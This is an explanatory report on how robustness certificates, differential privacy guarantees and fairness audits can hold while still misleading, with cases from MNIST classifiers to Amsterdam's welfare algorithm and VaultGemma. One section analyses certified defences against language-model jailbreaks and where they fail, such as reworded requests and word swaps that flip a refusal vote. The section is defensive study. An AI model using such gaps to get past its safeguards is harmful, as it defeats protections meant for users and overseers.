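Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the smallest plausible share of the vote for the winning label, and p₂ is the largest plausible share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The classifier that ignores its input has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its radius is 0.34 for every picture. Since the shares are estimated from a sample, a few certificates may be false. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1 per cent, with thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the classifier needed for each picture.

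Interval bounds certify a classifier without sampling. A program replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on the output of each part of the network. It issues a certificate if the winning label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit. Suppose a toy classifier has a single pixel x and scores label A as x + 0.1 and label B as x. If x is 0.5 and can change by 0.04, A's score is between 0.56 and 0.64 and B's is between 0.46 and 0.54, so A is certain to win. If x can change by 0.1, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6. They overlap, so the program issues no certificate, even though A always beats B by 0.1. The method is conservative because it ignores that both scores depend on the same pixel. Developers usually have to train a network specially to keep these ranges narrow.

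### A certified classifier that people disagreed with

In 2019 Huan Zhang and colleagues used interval bounds to train a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 1. For 87 per cent of the test pictures, they proved that the classifier would give the correct digit after any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the classifier was often wrong within that limit. They looked for changes to a picture that make people read it differently but leave the classifier's answer the same. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which looks the same to people but changes the classifier's answer. A program blended each of 100 test pictures towards a different digit,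 and one of the researchers altered 50 pictures by hand in a simple image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits.

At least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the automatically altered pictures and 88 per cent of the hand-altered ones. The certified classifier agreed with people on 60 per cent of the automatically altered pictures (the paper's results section gives 63) and on 12 per cent of the hand-altered ones. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent.

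Zhang's proof was correct. The classifier gave the automatically altered pictures their original label 96 per cent of the time, roughly as certified, but many of those pictures no longer showed the original digit. A limit of 0.4 on the change to each pixel is too large for these digits. With a limit of 0.5, anyone could turn every digit into the same flat grey square. At 0.4, it is still possible to fade some strokes and strengthen others until people see a different digit.

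Robust models did worse on this test than a classifier with no defence. On the automatically altered pictures that people had relabelled, the undefended classifier agreed with the new label 51 per cent of the time. A model called Binary-ABS, which had kept 60 per cent accuracy against ordinary attacks of the same size, agreed 8 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models to withstand larger and larger changes, and the models trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

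The usual tests didn't reveal this because MNIST consists of neat, centred digits and contains nothing like the altered pictures. Shortcuts can help a classifier do well on such a collection. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in MNIST, and remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it would be a poor clue in handwriting generally. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the models agree with people more often, though those trained for large limits still did worse than the undefended one.

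### Why a better distance is hard to find

A smaller limit would have avoided the worst of this, but it would also have covered fewer harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a straight-line length of 19. Random speckle of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is invisible. A classifier certified for all changes up to that length would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a certificate with a smaller limit wouldn't cover the speckle.

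An ideal distance would match human judgement, so that any two pictures of the same thing are closer together than any two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Somebody who had this distance for handwritten digits could keep one example of each digit and give every new picture the label of its nearest example. A new 3 would always be closer to the example 3 than to any other example, so the label would always be right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between pictures with different labels.

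So a certificate that exactly matched the concern would require solving the problem that the classifier was supposed to solve. But the lemma is about a perfect distance, and doesn't rule out an imperfect one that is right often enough to be useful for a particular job.

### Wrong answers with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered photographs by more than the certified distance while keeping their meaning and natural appearance. The classifiers gave wrong answers for the altered photographs and issued certificates for those answers. The certificates were true, because no picture within the stated distance of the altered one would have received a different answer. But a user who took a certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the picture would have been mistaken.

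The experiments on randomized smoothing compared the average certified radius of altered and ordinary pictures. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Collection | Noise (σ) | Radius, ordinary pictures | Radius, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
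| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's text describes the altered pictures as having larger certificates on average, but that is true only for CIFAR-10 and, barely, for ImageNet at the lowest noise level. At higher noise levels, the altered ImageNet pictures had clearly smaller certificates, so a small certificate might have served as a warning. That warning might not be reliable, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, and a fuller search could have found larger certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues also point out that no theory guarantees smaller certificates for altered pictures.

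Classifiers certified with interval bounds had the same weakness. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, they mislabelled and certified about 33 per cent of the altered pictures on average, but correctly labelled and certified only 28 or 29 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, add that publishing certificates can help an attacker, and recommend keeping them confidential.

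Cullen, Montague and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out some attacks and that partial security is better than none, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They call this likely result "security theatre", though they don't measure how often it happens. More practically, they complain that users can't tell what a radius means for their own data. A radius of 2 around a picture might contain every other picture in one collection and none in another.

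### What certificates cover in 2026

Since the two 2020 studies, researchers have applied certificates to much larger networks. *LipNeXt* extends them to models with billions of parameters. It limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and it does not use sampling.

The distances have grown much less. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in testing limits of 0.1 and 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, a limit of 0.3 was enough for their program to change what people saw in 21 of 100 digits. The standard MNIST benchmark at 0.3 therefore still rewards classifiers for ignoring some changes that alter which digit people see. CIFAR-10 looks safer, since the studies Tramèr and colleagues cite used changes of 25/255 or more to alter what people saw.

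For larger photographs, a certificate covers very little. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, compared with 72.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures. A colour photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A straight-line distance of 1.5 is enough to change two of these numbers from 0 to 1, or all of them by slightly less than 1/255, which is a single step of brightness. Such a change is far too small to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another, but the radius also excludes many changes that don't matter, such as a slight rotation. The same paper reports 44.3 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 41.4 per cent on a set of chest X-rays at a radius of 1.

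Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier proofs that ordinary randomized smoothing can't certify big pictures against large per-pixel changes without losing accuracy. The paper shows that a method could escape those limits if it used more than the shares of the vote, such as how quickly those shares change as the picture changes.

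### Certificates for language models

With language models, the distance is usually the number of characters or tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker changes. The concern is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. SmoothLLM, the first defence against jailbreaks with a formal certificate, makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model complies.

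Many jailbreaks add a string of text to a request. SmoothLLM's certificate, as formally stated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), depends on the assumption that, for some number k, such a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters of the added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate didn't drop to zero. Two of the curves they fitted to the Llama 2 results level off at 1.3 and 4.3 per cent.

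The original assumption is optimistic because it leaves out the attacks that survive, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative. Their replacement allows for a small rate of survival, which a developer estimates from experiments. In their worked example, the developer accepts a 5 per cent rate, and ten altered copies of each prompt are then enough for the defence to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. This is more realistic, but the estimate comes from known attacks, and they warn that it may not carry over to other attacks or models. They also assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, whereas a certificate was attractive because it would hold whatever the attacker did.

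*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need that assumption. Its system hides a random selection of the words in the user's message, has the model decide from the remaining words whether to refuse, and repeats this many times, taking the majority decision. An attacker who changes a few words can influence only the rounds in which at least one of those words is visible. Suppose a message has 100 words and ten are visible in each round. If the attacker changes six, about 48 per cent of the rounds include a changed word, so a refusal is guaranteed to survive only if it originally had at least 98 per cent of the vote. If the attacker changes seven, more than half the rounds include a changed word, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the refusal.

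Such a certificate can't cover a request that an attacker has completely reworded. It also holds only if the attacker can't change the system's instructions. Because the model itself assigns the label "refuse" or "comply", the method can equally certify a stable decision to comply with a harmful request.

The condition that Cheng and colleagues print is also too weak to guarantee what they claim. For example, a model might see a three-word message one word at a time. If two of the words lead it to refuse and the third leads it to comply, refusal wins by two votes to one. The printed condition certifies this refusal against a change to any one word, but an attacker can reverse the vote by replacing one of the refusing words with a complying one. Cheng and colleagues' experimental results don't depend on the condition. In tests on Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of one family of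 attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent.

### Privacy code that didn't meet its own definition

The digit classifier's guarantee was true, but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. In privacy software, auditors have repeatedly found guarantees that were themselves false because the code didn't do what the proof assumed.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a program for training classifiers with differential privacy. Its developers advertised ε = 0.21, with a δ of 1 in 100,000, and 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The auditors say this beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. The developers included Near and Darais, who later wrote NIST's draft guidelines on judging such claims.

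An auditor can use a membership inference attack to test a program's ε, which can't be read directly from the code. The attack guesses whether a picture was in the training data. If ε is 0.21, and leaving δ aside, its true positive rate can be at most e^0.21, or 1.23, times its false positive rate. The auditors trained 100,000 classifiers on the ordinary MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one deliberately mislabelled picture. They guessed "yes" whenever a classifier fitted the additional picture unusually well. They were right for 4,922 of the classifiers trained on it and wrong for 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the ratio was at least 16, which puts ε above 2.79.

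The cause was an arithmetic error. The program processes pictures in batches and limits how much each picture can affect the result. The code already accounted for the batch size when applying this limit, but it divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. With batches of 4,096 pictures, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. With the right amount of noise, the classifier was much less accurate, so the error explains at least part of the remarkable result.

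The auditors trained far more classifiers than they needed. They estimated that 1,000, which take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the advertised figure with 99 per cent confidence. They also knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy code.

### An audit of twelve libraries

Training thousands of models is impractical for most software, and the result doesn't show where the error is. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs less computation and checks the program's internal steps. It runs the program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times. In the second run, it replaces the output of every noise-adding step with the output from the first run. Everything outside those steps should then be identical. If anything differs, private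 data have leaked into a part of the program that adds no noise. The test also checks whether the one record changed the input to any noise-adding step by more than the developers had allowed for.

The paper's summary counts 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Its table of results marks 12 errors, in eight of the 12 libraries. One of these, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the reported privacy loss too high, so it exposes nobody. The others include:

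- SmartNoise's covariance code limited the extreme values in a dataset, but then calculated its result from the original data. A single extreme record could change the result by far more than the noise was designed to hide.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could run two noisy procedures on the same column, each with a privacy cost of ε, and record the cost of only one.
- Diffprivlib's logistic regression took its list of possible labels from the data. If only one patient had a rare disease, its presence on the list would reveal that the patient's record was there.
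- In Synthcity, the formula for the amount of noise could come out as zero.
- Private-PGM used too small a value for how much one record could change a score. The original research code had the right value, so the error apparently crept in when somebody moved the method to the new library.

These are flaws in the code, not in the mathematics of differential privacy, and Cebere and colleagues blame the gap between abstract definitions and everyday programming. The error they found in Opacus, a popular library for private machine learning, is that the code treats the number of records as public. This is fine if neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record, but not if they differ by an added or removed one. A similar report about Opacus had been open for more than two years. For new projects, Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP, which restrict programmers to vetted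 operations and track the privacy loss automatically.

The count of 12 or 13 is a poor guide to how common such errors are. Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each method at the first error, so there may be more. They found nothing wrong in the parts they tested of OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and Google's library, but they tried only certain pairs of datasets. They could easily have missed an error that appears only with unusual data, or once in 10,000 runs. One successful attack is enough to refute a guarantee, but failed attacks can't establish one, because differential privacy must hold for every possible record. The 2022 audit has the same limitation. If the mislabelled picture had revealed nothing, another picture might have. The audit's figure of 2.79 is also only a minimum.

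These audits also rely on the definition being right. They can show that a program adds too little noise for its stated ε, but not that ε is small enough or that the developers chose the right privacy unit. An equivalent check of the digit classifier would have found nothing wrong, because the proof was correct and the classifier behaved as it guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues found the problem by asking people what they saw in the pictures.

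## Deployed systems that met a fairness or privacy measure

Deployed systems are harder to examine than digit classifiers because the organizations that run them usually keep the data private. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and academics studying one system at a time, and they are more likely to write about a failure than about a system that worked. A case report can show that a system met a measure and still did harm, and often explain how, but even many such reports can't show how common this is.

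Openness also affects which cases come to light, so the best-documented failure is that of Amsterdam, one of the more careful developers. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, learned from Rotterdam that the city had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam handed over code and documents as soon as the reporters asked because, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it was confident it had built a fair system.

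### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review welfare applications and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

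The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and flagged those above 0.56 as worth investigating.

To judge fairness, the city chose what Lighthouse calls the false positive share: the number of people wrongly flagged in a group, divided by everyone in the group. The choice had a sensible reason. A needless investigation is a burden, and the city wanted each group to bear the same amount of it. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on the choice:

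| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Nothing to investigate, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The figures also imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. Because of this difference, a model could have met the city's measure perfectly and still put non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Suppose the developers had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who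 were wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent, the same as for the Dutch. Only about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the Dutch.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

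The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and a faulty application. After retraining, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. The gap between men and women remained because nobody had tried to correct it.

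The reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 applications in a live pilot in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and Lighthouse found that it was hardly any better at picking cases that warranted investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

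Nobody has established why the bias changed direction, and some of the change may be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men. With a 22 per cent gap, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the men, the chance would be about one in thirty. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which fits a sample of this size. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination, a weaker finding than that discrimination had occurred.

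The excess of investigations more likely came from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases and 7 per cent of ordinary applicants truly needed investigating, and the two groups were otherwise alike, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem, but not the new bias.

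### Parents, and a claim about trade-offs

The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migration background overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes. The figures that Lighthouse obtained cover one trait at a time, so they don't show whether that happened.

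Lighthouse draws a broader lesson from the reweighting, which shrank the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. This is stronger than the impossibility theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute, which rule out making certain measures all equal at once but allow a developer to bring every one of them closer to equality. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 who need investigating in group A and 40 in group B. A model correctly flags 30 people in A and 28 in B. It wrongly flags 30 in A and 12 in B, and then someone finds a new piece of information that clears 15 of the 30:

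| Measure | A before | A after | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| False positive share | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 33% | 30% |

Every gap shrinks, and the model misses no more cases than before. In Amsterdam, however, the gaps ran in opposite directions. Flagged non-Dutch applicants were already less likely than flagged Dutch applicants to turn out innocent, so removing wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants tended to push their false discovery rate further below the Dutch rate.

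All of this evidence has gaps. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to the city and got totals back. The city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain. The city also admitted that labeling applications as "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. Accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the city's platform, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse says no direct comparison was possible, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection.

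The fairness measure did some good here, because the city kept calculating it after launch and abandoned the model when the result was bad. But the first passing result, calculated on old applications, had been enough for the city to start a pilot on real applicants. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, marks the model as out of use. Yet a version last edited in September 2025 still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics. Caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals, now make the selection again.

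### A health score that predicted the wrong thing accurately

In Amsterdam, the measure changed between the test and the pilot. A score used by American hospitals consistently met, at least roughly, a standard that a fairness audit might apply, but it still disadvantaged Black patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals and insurers used the score to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year from a year of insurance records, excluding race.

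Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large teaching hospital, a combination of data that outside researchers rarely get. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to have similar costs, so the score's maker could have truthfully reported that it was roughly calibrated within each race.

However, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

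The reason was that about $1,800 less a year was spent on care for a Black patient than for an equally sick white patient. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely causes. A score that predicts spending correctly will therefore rate a Black patient as lower risk than a white patient who is just as sick. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

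The researchers also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Neither model used race, and the second reached the higher figure without a fairness constraint because it predicted an outcome closer to what the programme was for.

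Counting recorded conditions can understate illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients have worse access to care, the true gap in health may be larger than the recorded gap.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company combined predictions of health and cost, which cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. News reports identified the product as Impact Pro, made by Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The 84 per cent figure comes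 from a trial on stored data. It is good evidence that the change reduces the disparity in such data, but it does not show how many hospitals adopted the change or whether more Black patients got help.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a fairness calculation for certain automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The law was meant "to combat discrimination in hiring", according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

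The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30 and 24 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb by which they suspect discrimination if the ratio is below 0.8. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men complies by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although the employer might then face a claim under other laws.

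Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the audit treats everyone above the median score as selected, which may be far from how the employer uses the tool. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning both groups are selected at the same rate. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

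Like demographic parity, the ratio also doesn't account for whether applicants were qualified, and the law requires it only for sex, race and combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024) therefore calls the exercise a "disparate impact audit" rather than a "bias audit". A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or every applicant with a disability, without affecting any figure the law requires.

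Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024: 116 audits in 44 reports. About half, 53 per cent, contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex. So the audits did bring some disparities into the open, but several features made them a poor guide to any one employer:

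- An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on.
- Where there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some of them generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which tests nothing about the tool.
- Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and this often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.
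- In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

When demographic data are missing, a reported ratio can be above 0.8 while the true one is below it. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation for the published audits, assigning every unknown applicant to one group, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

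Some vendors still announced success. One wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, though the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" various standards, including tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

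Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers also suspected that companies post favourable audits and hold back damaging ones, since a lawyer may consider a fine less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. That would bias the record towards success, the opposite of the bias from journalism. But the many low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found suggest that, even if companies do withhold damaging audits, some still get published.

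The law was barely enforced for its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the agency responsible, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert, advised companies to expect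 more aggressive enforcement and to list any automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't make the median a better stand-in for an employer's real cutoff.

### Apple's daily allowance

Privacy measures raise a different problem for outsiders, because a company can truthfully say that it uses differential privacy without saying how strong the guarantee is. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data about typing and emoji from its customers' devices. Each device would add noise before sending anything, so Apple would never receive the original data. Apple did not publish its values of epsilon, the parameter that determines how strong the guarantee is.

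In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked out the epsilon values by reverse-engineering the software on Apple's computers. Each item a computer sent had a respectable epsilon of 1 or 2, but a computer could send many items, and privacy losses add up. Across the four uses Apple had announced, the software allowed a total epsilon of 16 per day, enough for the odds of a guess about a user to change by a factor of almost 9 million. After two weeks the total could reach 224, which makes the guarantee meaningless in practice.

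Apple disputed the conclusion, arguing mainly that the researchers had added up losses as though somebody could link all of one person's contributions across different kinds of data and different days. Apple says it removes identifiers and IP addresses on arrival and collects the data only from people who agree to share it. If that is right, an outsider who obtained the data couldn't easily assemble one person's contributions, and the real risk is much lower than one would infer from 224.

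That defence is reasonable, but it depends on Apple's conduct, and Apple added noise on the device so that customers wouldn't have to trust the company. A promise to discard IP addresses is an ordinary privacy policy. The formal guarantee covers whatever the device sends, and over several weeks it allows that data to reveal a great deal about a customer.

Apple has since published an overview with its own figures. The epsilon is 4 for emoji, with one contribution a day, and 8 for new words typed on the keyboard, with two a day, so new words alone come to 16 a day. Publishing these figures was an improvement because anyone can now calculate the daily total. The figures can also overstate the privacy risk, as in Cyffers's emoji survey. In April 2025 Apple said it was using the same approach for Genmoji, a newer feature that draws emoji from a written description. Apple asks phones whether a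 particular fragment of a request has appeared on them, and each phone sends back a noisy answer, so Apple learns which requests are popular.

### VaultGemma's guarantee for a stretch of text

When Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, in September 2025, it also published the model's differential privacy guarantee. Developers often apply differential privacy only when they adapt a finished model to new data. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the model may already have memorized private details from its original training data. Google therefore trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the beginning, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in 10 billion.

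The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Google's software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence has no fixed relation to a person or a document. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the post that announced the model, that if a private fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever the data clearly belong to particular users. Web pages, code and scientific articles mostly aren't labelled by user.

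The first half of that explanation slightly overstates the protection. With an epsilon of 2, and ignoring delta, an attacker who thinks a sequence has a 1 per cent chance of being in the training data could become at most 7 per cent sure that it is. An attacker who starts at 50 per cent could reach 88 per cent. These are worst-case limits, and they are much tighter than those for most models that claim differential privacy.

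Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Google's method for mixing sources could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the technical report states that repeated sequences count as separate units. A short letter that appeared seven times would have a combined epsilon of 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. The same applies to someone whose illness is mentioned in seven different news articles.

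VaultGemma's training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, and the delta multiplied by the number of sequences is about 1.4. The stated delta alone would therefore also allow a procedure that published one randomly chosen sequence in full. VaultGemma's training instead adds Gaussian noise, for which the guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing outright, so a much smaller delta would hold at a somewhat higher epsilon. But a customer who had only the published epsilon and delta couldn't tell which kind of procedure was used.

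Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with changes of up to 10 per cent. Earlier Gemma models did this at detectable rates, and VaultGemma never did. The result is encouraging and agrees with the theory, but the test only detects near-verbatim copying. A model that had learned somebody's diagnosis from twenty pages and stated it in different words would pass.

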